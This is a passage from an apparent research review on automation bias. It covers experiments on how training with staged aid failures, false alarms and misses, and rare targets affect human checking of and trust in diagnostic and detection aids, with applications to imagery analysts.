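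Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The experiments in which the automation failed during training are a little more encouraging, but most tested engineering students running a simulated machine, and none tested imagery analysts.

### A life-support system and its diagnostic aid

Most of the evidence comes from one laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes its task, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The system normally runs by itself. When a valve leaks or a sensor fails, an alarm comes on and an aid displays a diagnosis. The operator then sends a repair order. The system recovers a minute after a correct order, but after a wrong one the alarm stays red and the operator has to keep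 controlling the system by hand, so operators soon find out that a diagnosis was mistaken. Meanwhile, they have to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appears.

Operators can verify a diagnosis before acting on it by opening tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays hidden until the operator clicks on it and disappears again after ten seconds, so the computer can log exactly what the operator opened. The researchers worked out in advance which checks would settle each diagnosis. The simplest faults need two readings and harder ones three or four, while the hardest need two readings and two test adjustments to the system. The measure of checking is then

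share of necessary checks = necessary checks made / checks needed

An operator who opens three of four necessary readings scores 75 percent, and the shortfall measures complacency. An analyst can always search another treeline in a satellite image, so it would be hard to list the necessary checks.

In the first of two experiments, Manzey and colleagues divided 56 engineering students into four groups of 14. Three groups used different versions of the aid, and the fourth worked without it. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and then got one wrong. Of the 42 students with the aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the researchers had told them the aid was not perfect and had explicitly warned them to check it. Of the 14 students without it, 13 identified the same fault correctly.

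### Telling trainees about errors or showing them

In an earlier Berlin experiment with 24 participants, some encountered rare wrong diagnoses during training, while the researchers only warned the others that errors could occur. According to the summary in Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, those who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly.

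When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, five participants (about 21 percent) followed it. These five had generally not verified the aid's diagnoses properly. Five errors across two groups are too few to show whether the training reduced errors, so this experiment mainly provides evidence about checking.

Bahner and colleagues then tested a different kind of failure with another 24 engineering students, one of whom they left out of the analysis for not following instructions. The researchers told all the students that the aid might fail. For half of them, the aid also failed to raise an alarm for two of the ten faults in training. The students wrote down every fault they noticed and got feedback after each 20-minute unit, to make sure they knew when the aid had missed one.

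The test took place on the same day and lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Only told about failures | Also met missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while no alarm was on | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
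| Relevant readings opened before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The figures in the last two rows are averages for all the students, since the groups hardly differed.

Students who had experienced missed alarms monitored the system more closely while the aid was silent, and far fewer of them overlooked the first fault without an alarm. The difference in monitoring was barely significant, but the difference in overlooked faults was clear (p < 0.01). The percentages imply that 2 of these 11 students overlooked the fault, compared with 8 of the 10 who had only heard about failures. A couple of students seem to be missing from the second group's count, and the paper doesn't explain why.

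By the second missed fault, the groups performed almost equally well. Students who had only been told about failures had now experienced one, and they seem to have learned from it what the others learned in training. This suggests that the training mainly protects people against the first real failure, which could still matter a great deal if that failure is a missed missile launcher.

It is less clear whether people have to experience the failures themselves. The two groups also learned different things about how good the aid was, because one saw it catch eight faults out of ten and the other saw it catch all ten. A student who has seen a perfect record has some reason to watch less closely. The Haifa radar analysts changed their criterion when researchers told them what share of the cues was correct, so giving people an exact figure might have some of the same effect as staging a failure.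 The study could have tested this with a third group that was told the aid would miss about one fault in five.

### Little transfer between kinds of failure

Missed alarms in training did not change how students treated the aid's diagnoses. Whichever training they had received, they opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings, and roughly three-quarters of them followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, participants who had encountered wrong diagnoses checked later ones more carefully, but they did not look at the system more often while the aid was silent.

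| Failure met in training | Watching while the aid is silent | Checking the aid's diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Missed alarms | Increased | No clear change |
| Wrong diagnoses | No clear change | Increased |

Bahner and colleagues concluded that people judge each function of an aid separately. They consider this desirable because a fault in one function is not necessarily a reason to distrust another. The students who experienced missed alarms had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, so they had no particular reason to doubt its diagnoses. Training therefore has to include failures of every function that matters.

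For imagery, this would mean that trainees who practise on pictures with unmarked targets become readier to search outside the boxes, but no readier to question what is inside them. Trainees who see only false boxes would learn to inspect boxes, but might search the rest of the picture no better than before. The analogy is loose because the Berlin operators could watch the gauges during quiet periods and check diagnoses during alarms, whereas an analyst has to do both kinds of looking in the same picture, often in the same minute. More care over the boxes could easily leave less time for searching the rest of the picture.

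The experiments also can't rule out some transfer. Each group had only 11 or 12 people, so if missed alarms in training had reduced the share who followed the wrong diagnosis by 30 percentage points, the difference would probably have gone undetected. The finding that wrong diagnoses didn't increase watching comes from an exploratory analysis of a similarly small sample.

However, a larger experiment by another research group agrees with the Berlin results. In it, 45 people trained for three and a half hours with one of three aids: one that worked perfectly, one that sometimes gave wrong diagnoses, and one that sometimes missed faults. A week later, they all took a three-hour test that included a wrong diagnosis and a missed fault. Those who had trained with the aid that missed faults showed very high automation bias when given a wrong diagnosis.

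Practice with only missed targets could make an analyst more inclined to accept a false detection, as well as failing to prepare them for one. If an aid misses faults but is right about every fault it reports, a trainee repeatedly sees evidence that its reports can be trusted. Neither research group designed its experiment to test whether this happens.

In the 45-person experiment, wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar result for an aid's first failure. Participants ran a simulated environmental process and received perfect advice for several trials. Then one group received wrong advice and another received none. Losing the advice made people slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more.

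Wickens and colleagues suggest that aids should show lower confidence when conditions are uncertain. People who are used to getting advice can probably tell when none arrives, and then they do the work themselves. But an analyst who sees no box in one corner of an image can't tell whether the software has failed or the corner is empty. The result from Wickens and colleagues therefore doesn't mean that analysts can worry less about missed targets than about false boxes.

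### First and second failures

The second experiment by Manzey and colleagues tested whether a failure still has an effect after a long run of good advice. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already published the same experiment in 2010 in *Misuse of automation*, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

The 88 engineering students first practised the task by hand and had to pass a 45-minute test. They then worked with the aid in four groups of 22. For two groups, the aid's first diagnosis of the session was wrong. Each group then received either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses followed by a wrong one, which was the first failure for half of the students and the second for the rest.

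| Students who followed the last wrong diagnosis | First failure | Second failure |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

Overall, 20 percent of the students followed the wrong diagnosis when it was the first they had seen, and 5 percent did when it was the second. The published test gives a p-value below 0.03. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small counts better, gives 0.049, so the evidence for fewer errors is borderline.

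Almost all of the difference comes from the students who worked with the aid for half an hour. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students who had not experienced a failure made errors, compared with two who had, which is almost no difference. This comparison matters more in practice because a real aid would normally have a long run of successes between failures. The protection may have faded over two hours. But errors among students who had not experienced a failure also fell, from six to three, although a longer run of good advice should have made them more complacent. With counts this low, both changes could be due to chance.

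The effect on checking is better established. Among the students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses, those who had experienced an early failure made 97.4 percent of the necessary checks, and the others made 92.0 percent. The early failure therefore cut the share of skipped checks by about two-thirds, from 8.0 to 2.6 percent. The gap showed no sign of closing over the two hours.

Trust in the aid, which students rated on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and at the end, followed a different pattern. One early failure reduced it sharply, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Even then, it stayed below the trust of students who had not experienced a failure. A second failure lowered it again, but by less.

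Failures therefore affected both trust and checking more than successes did. Correct diagnoses slowly rebuilt students' trust in the aid, but 20 in a row did not measurably reduce how many of the necessary checks they made. They still made almost all of them, so a rise in reported trust doesn't by itself mean that someone has become careless.

Thorough checking was also easy in this task, because the readings settled whether a diagnosis was right. Students who had experienced an automation failure took no longer to decide. A second look at an image doesn't give an analyst the same certainty, so one who becomes more suspicious of boxes may reject correct cues along with false ones, as the Haifa analysts did. A test of this training for imagery would have to count the correct cues people reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

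In the Berlin experiments, students' reliance on the aid differed more from one experiment to another than between students who had and hadn't seen it fail. Among students who had never seen the aid give a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent followed one in the missed-alarm experiment, 43 percent in the comparison of three aids and 20 percent in the experiment on first and second failures. One possible reason is that the students were prepared differently. Only the experiment with the lowest rate excluded students who couldn't pass a practical test of diagnosing faults by hand. The comparison of three aids required a written test and gave students 40 minutes of unaided work before they got the aid. Being good at the task may therefore protect people about as well as having seen the aid fail. This is only a guess, because the experiments also differed in other ways, including the faults and the form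 of the aid, but an experiment that varied both kinds of training at once could easily test it.

### Following wrong advice after checking it

In the comparison of three aids, 18 people followed the wrong diagnosis. Of these, 11 had opened every reading they needed to check it, and those readings plainly contradicted it.

While the aid was right, students who later caught its mistake spent no longer on each reading than those who missed it. When the aid's diagnosis was wrong, the students who caught it slowed down and studied the readings, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues compare this with a study of pilots by Schriver and colleagues, in which experts gave more attention to the signs of a failure when there was one. Expertise might therefore help more by making people stop when something doesn't fit than by making them check more often.

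In the experiment on first and second failures, the researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected the last diagnosis, then asked what the readings had been. Of the 11 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis, six had skipped a necessary check. The other five had made every necessary check, but four of them could not correctly report what they had seen. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis but couldn't clearly explain the decision to accept it. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall every reading.

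Manzey and colleagues call this looking but not seeing, meaning that the students kept up the routine of checking but had stopped paying attention to it. Expectation could explain the result about as well. Three of the four students said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as the wrong diagnosis implied, when it was in fact much too low. They may have read the gauge as they expected it to be, or worked out afterwards what it must have shown. The students were questioned only after they had made the decision, so we can't tell from their answers whether the cause was inattention or expectation.

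Under either explanation, a record of clicks overstates how well people check. This somewhat weakens the case for failure training, whose clearest effect is on the number of readings people open. An agency that monitors its analysts would have the same problem, because it could log that an analyst zoomed in on every box without knowing whether the analyst would have noticed a fuel truck. It might learn more by comparing the time analysts spend on incorrect boxes with the time they spend on correct ones.

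### Professionals, lasting effects and newer AI tools

No experiment seems to have tested failure training on working analysts, radiologists or screeners. Professionals do make the errors it is meant to prevent. Manzey and colleagues describe a study by Sarter and Schroeder in which pilots received automated advice about ice on the aircraft. Correct advice improved their decisions, but they did worse with wrong advice than with none, even though they could feel from the aircraft's behaviour that the advice was wrong. It is unknown whether an hour of staged failures would change the habits of someone with 20 years in the job. Such a person has probably seen plenty of software fail already, so the staged failures might teach them less than they taught the students.

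The experiments also provide little evidence about how long the effect lasts. In Berlin, the early failure and the final test were at most about two hours apart. In the 45-person experiment, the gap was a week, and the differences in trust that training had created disappeared during the test session. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that habits of reliance form over months and years, while a laboratory experiment has only a few hours. Each Berlin student also faced only one wrong diagnosis in the final test, plus two missed faults in the missed-alarm experiment, so the results can't distinguish an occasional lapse from a settled habit of deferring to the aid.

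In a discouraging laboratory result on a visual task, participants had to judge lengths quickly with help from a reliable but imperfect aid. Whether or not they had met early failures in training, they seemed to use a single source of information rather than combine the aid's advice with their own judgement. Time pressure may explain this, since checking takes time, but the task resembles looking at images more than diagnosing a leaking valve does.

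Research on newer AI tools has mostly measured whether people use a tool less after it fails, not whether they check it more. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 American adults saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then said how much they would pay to use the tool on a new diagram, knowing they would receive 50 cents if it succeeded.

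Average bids fell from 27 cents after participants watched one failure in ten attempts to 24 cents after three failures and 21 cents after five. If participants bid what the chance of a reward was worth to them, they acted as if the chance of success had fallen from 54 to 42 percent, while the success rate they had watched fell from 90 to 50 percent. Such a small adjustment could be reasonable, because ten attempts are a small sample and participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, which might fail for other reasons. Whether the failures came on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference.

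Other recent work suggests that failures do little to reduce reliance unless people find out about them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants received advice from language models. Without feedback, participants in the final trials still changed their minds in response to the advice 89 percent of the time when they had been unsure of their answer and 44 percent of the time when they had been confident. Participants who were given the right answers learned to discount bad advice, whether it came from simple hints or conversations with a model.

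However, feedback may not be enough to change what people believe about an AI. In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), users' stated beliefs did not reliably change after corrective feedback, and the paper suggests trying a running summary of the AI's performance instead. Some users may have repeated their earlier answers because they were tired of being asked the same question.

Feedback would be the hardest part of the Berlin training to reproduce in imagery work. An operator who sends the wrong repair order sees a red light within about a minute. The English mammogram readers had no such signal when their aid became much worse, and an analyst who overlooks an unmarked launcher may never learn of the mistake. A training programme could provide this feedback by using old images whose contents later evidence has confirmed, and by showing trainees both the false boxes they accepted and the unmarked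 targets they missed.

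## How the kind of detection error changes later reliance

Outside training programmes, analysts judge a detection aid by the errors they happen to notice, and false alarms are much easier to notice than misses. If the two kinds of error affect later behaviour differently, an analyst's habits could depend as much on which errors are visible as on how good the aid is.

### Meyer's prediction and its tests

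Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance on silence implies that people's response to a cue should depend on how often cues are correct, and their response to silence on how often silence is correct. False alarms should therefore reduce only compliance (the cry-wolf effect), and misses should reduce only reliance on silence.

Early tests with simulated drones only partly supported the prediction that misses reduce reliance on an aid's silence while false alarms reduce compliance with its alarms. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) describes an experiment by Dixon and Wickens in which pilots flew a drone and searched for targets while an aid monitored the drone's gauges. More misses reduced only reliance on silence, but more false alarms seemed to reduce both reliance and compliance. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation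 in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during a similar task. Frequent false alarms drew the pilots' attention to the gauges and away from their other work, an effect predicted only for misses. Neither experiment had enough statistical power to test the prediction conclusively.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley therefore ran a test with many more errors. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened in half of the 80 trials. One group had no aid. The others heard a spoken alert from an aid that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect, and after each trial the screen showed whether their answer was right.

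| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct alerts | – | 40 | 40 | 8 |
| False alarms | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| Missed failures | – | 0 | 0 | 32 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time after a correct alert | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |
| Agreement with correct silence | – | 93% | 92% | 82% |

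Misses did not reduce compliance, as Meyer predicted. Students whose aid missed most failures still responded at once to the few alerts it gave. False alarms made students much slower to respond, probably because they checked the gauge first.

Both imperfect aids were right in 60 percent of trials, but only the one that gave false alarms clearly left students worse off than no aid. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025) cites a threshold of about 70 to 75 percent reliability, below which an aid may do more harm than good. That threshold doesn't distinguish between kinds of error, which made a large difference here.

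The evidence that false alarms also reduced reliance on silence is less direct. Before any alert or failure, students with the false-alarm aid tracked the moving target much less accurately than those with the perfect aid. They were apparently watching the gauge, although silence from their aid always meant that nothing was wrong. But this aid gave an alert in 72 of the 80 trials, so students may have checked the gauge early just to prepare for the next alert. Dixon and colleagues pointed out that any such preparation had not helped much, because the students were slow to respond once the alert came. Although the false alarms drew attention away from tracking, they did not lead students to report more failures when the aid was silent, and answers on those trials were almost the same as with the perfect aid.

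Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler later found an effect on people's answers as well. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance in an Aided Visual Scanning Task*, they had 60 students look for the digit 3 in blurred pictures, a task meant to resemble baggage screening. Before each picture, students saw a red cue for a threat or a green cue for no threat. The researchers varied how often each colour was correct and measured reliance by comparing each student's criterion with and without cues.

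Making the green cue less accurate did not change how students responded to the red one. But the accuracy of the red cue did affect their use of the green one. Students relied on the green cue when 95 percent of red cues were correct, but stopped using it when a quarter of red cues were false, even though the green cue was right 90 percent of the time. Ideally, someone with their unaided ability (a d′ of about 1.4) would have raised the criterion by about 1.6 in response to that green cue.

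Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that this asymmetry may arise because people are more afraid of missing a target than of raising a false alarm. Any loss of trust in the aid would then first make them less willing to answer "no threat". This seems plausible for analysts, who may have more to fear from an overlooked launcher than from an unnecessary second look. Another common explanation, that people notice false alarms more than misses, doesn't fit this experiment well because both cues were equally visible and students got feedback after every trial.

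Misses sometimes damage trust more widely than false alarms do, though. In *Experimental Investigation of Simultaneous Use of Automation and Alert Systems* (Maehigashi, Miwa and colleagues, 2014), 40 students searched for letters while software steered a vehicle along a line and a separate alert system warned them when the steering failed. False alarms slowed their response to a later, correct alert, while misses did not. But when the alert system missed failures, students also lost trust in the steering software, which was performing no worse than before. They may have paid more attention to the steering failures because nothing had warned them. An analyst who uses one program to check another's detections could similarly lose trust in the wrong one.

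### Rare targets make most cues false

All these experiments used frequent targets or failures. When targets are rare, even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a detector marks 95 percent of image tiles that contain a launcher and only 5 percent of those that don't. If b is the share of tiles with a launcher, h the share of those tiles that the detector marks, and f the share of empty tiles that it marks, then

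share of cues that are correct = b · h / [b · h + (1 − b) · f]

If only 100 tiles in 10,000 contain a launcher, the detector marks 95 of them and 495 empty ones, so 16 percent of its cues are correct. Dixon and colleagues lowered the share of correct alerts to 56 percent only by giving false alarms in 80 percent of the trials that had no failure. An analyst searching for rare targets can therefore see a larger share of false alerts than their participants did, even with a much better detector.

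Such an analyst would be right to doubt each cue, since "no target" is the correct answer for 84 percent of them. But skipping the marked tiles would usually be a mistake, because inspecting them takes about six looks per launcher, compared with about 100 when picking tiles at random. Skipping them makes sense only if the burden of a look exceeds about a sixth of the benefit of finding a launcher. Low compliance may therefore be rational even when low attention is not, and researchers can't distinguish the two if they record only the analyst's final answers.

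The same arithmetic makes misses hard to notice. If the detector began to mark only 75 percent of the launchers, it would miss 25 instead of 5, but the share of unmarked tiles that were empty would fall only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent. An analyst who judged the detector by that share would see almost no change.

### Seeing an aid err, and knowing why

People can also lose trust in an aid that is still worth using. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) describes three studies in which students decided whether photographs of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier, and an automated aid gave its own answer. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable versions.

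Telling students why the aid might make mistakes restored some of their trust and made them rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted. An explanation can make an error seem excusable, but to use an aid well, an analyst also needs to know when to expect errors and how common they are.

Wickens, in *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, recommends telling people when automation is likely to fail before they use it. One example is a self-driving car whose sensor cannot detect low-contrast objects in poor visibility. Wickens and colleagues reviewed 15 studies on making automation easier to understand. Twelve found that doing so reduced the harm from failures, and none found that it increased harm. These results are encouraging, but the methods ranged from training to live displays of the software's confidence, so they provide little evidence about the effect of explanations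 alone.

People may react to errors partly because they believe machines should be perfect, a belief researchers call the perfect automation schema. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, earlier work separated high expectations of automation from the all-or-none belief that it works perfectly or not at all, and found that only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after errors. Someone can therefore expect a lot from a detector and still use it after its first mistake.

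### Errors on easy targets

Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) had people search for targets with an aid that made errors either on easy images or only on difficult ones. Errors on easy images damaged trust more, and people who had seen them also disagreed with the aid more on difficult images, where they needed it most. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, explains that people seem to use their own perception to judge what software should be able to detect. A detector that misses an obvious target therefore seems to them unlikely to find a hidden one.

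Analysts who see a detector miss an easy target can be wrong to infer that it will also miss harder ones, because targets that are hard for people aren't always hard for software. A detector might miss an obvious launcher because of an unusual paint scheme and still find one that is too small or faint for most analysts to notice.

Skilled analysts may be especially likely to make this mistake, because more targets look easy to them. They also catch more of the aid's misses. In a hypothetical example, an aid marks 80 of 100 launchers, while an expert would find 85 without it and a novice would find 50.

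| Out of 100 launchers (invented figures) | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Found by the person but missed by the aid | 6 | 14 |
| Found by the aid but missed by the person | 36 | 9 |
| Found by at least one of them | 86 | 94 |

The novice sees the aid help far more often than it fails, while the expert sees it fail more often than it makes a difference and could easily conclude that it is useless. But without the aid, the expert would find nine fewer launchers in every hundred, and those nine may be the most important if they are the best hidden.

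Nobody seems to have tested whether skilled analysts abandon useful aids for this reason. Madhavan and colleagues varied the difficulty of the images, not the skill of the participants. Skill could also make analysts less likely to abandon an aid, if experience helps them understand why software might fail on a target that is obvious to them. To test this, researchers could show the same errors to people of different measured skill, then record how often they accept correct cues on difficult images.

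Müller points out that easy misses and easy false alarms had similar effects on trust in the experiment by Madhavan and colleagues. Most studies that found false alarms more harmful than misses used difficult tasks, in which people may not have noticed many of the misses. Unnoticed misses can't fully explain those findings, since the students searching for a 3 had a difficult task but learned of every miss. Still, these results suggest that an agency could change how its analysts regard a detector just by showing them more of its misses.

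### What people hold against newer detectors

Müller's study used a simulated AI that marked people near railway tracks with red ellipses, much as a detector marks vehicles in drone video. In the first experiment, 33 participants watched 48 sequences of ten images and rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. They saw the original images beside the marked ones, so people the AI missed were fairly easy to spot.

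The average rating was 95 when the AI marked everyone. It fell to 66 when the AI missed people who were harder to see and to 54 when it missed people in plain sight. Whether the AI missed anyone affected ratings more than how obvious the miss was. Even when the missed people were barely visible, ratings were only about 70.

Participants also judged the AI by the danger to the person it had missed, even though the instructions had said that the AI could not assess danger and only had to detect people. For the less obvious misses, the rating was 36 when the person was on the tracks close to the train and 82 when the person was far away and off the tracks. An analyst might likewise judge a detector more harshly for missing one launcher than for missing several trucks, even if the two were equally hard for the software to detect. That would be reasonable when deciding whether the detector is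 safe to use for launchers, but it would be a poor way to estimate how many vehicles it will miss.

Ratings like these don't show what people will do with the aid next. Müller's participants had no task of their own in which they could follow or ignore it. Wickens notes that trust and use are often only weakly correlated, because people may use software they distrust when they are busy or their employer requires it, and may do a task themselves because they enjoy it, even when they trust the software. In the 2025 airport experiment on wrongly placed cues, the aid's errors made screeners miss more knives but, according to Müller, did not lower their trust, so a survey of trust would not have revealed the problem.

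### Recovery after errors

The Berlin students who encountered an early failure in training regained most of their trust after about 20 correct diagnoses. Two later studies from the same university tested whether people forgive a machine less readily than a human.

*Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three online experiments in which people received ten recommendations. For half of the participants, the seventh recommendation was obviously wrong. In one experiment, 268 people estimated how much of a simulated X-ray was suspiciously bright. Those who had seen the error trusted and agreed with their adviser less. They trusted a human colleague more than an AI (83 compared with 66 on a 100-point scale), but the error had about the same effect whether the adviser was human or AI.

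The effect of the error may be smaller than it looks. The researchers excluded 32 people, about a fifth of the group that saw the error, because they had followed the obviously wrong recommendation exactly and might not have been paying attention. Those excluded probably included some of the most trusting people, and nobody in the other group could be excluded this way. The measure of agreement also seems to cover all ten trials, so it would fall when people sensibly rejected the one bad recommendation.

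The second study, *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Kugler and colleagues, 2023), also used a simulated X-ray task. It gave the same participants perfect support, then imperfect support, then perfect support again, which avoids comparing two groups that were filtered differently. The researchers described the adviser to some participants as an AI, to others as a human expert and to the rest as a human novice.

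Trust grew during the first phase, fell when the errors began and recovered after they stopped. Participants' use of the advice and their estimates of its reliability followed the same pattern. They trusted the human expert most, the AI less and the novice least. But they forgave all three to a similar degree, with no sign that they judged the AI's errors more harshly. The researchers call this an imperfect automation schema, because from the start people expected less of the AI than of a human expert. In a short definition of the term in *Imperfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Manzey and colleagues describe the recovery as slow.

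Analysts may find it harder to regain trust than these participants did. The experiment began with perfect support, so it doesn't show how people come to trust an aid that performs badly from the start. It also ended with perfect support, which no real detector provides. When only 16 percent of cues are correct, the chance of three correct cues in a row is about 0.4 percent, so an analyst will hardly ever see the kind of run that restored trust in the laboratory.

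The participants also kept seeing the adviser's recommendations after it had failed. But an analyst who switches the boxes off, as three of the airport screeners did throughout their experiment, won't find out if the software improves unless someone else shows them the results.
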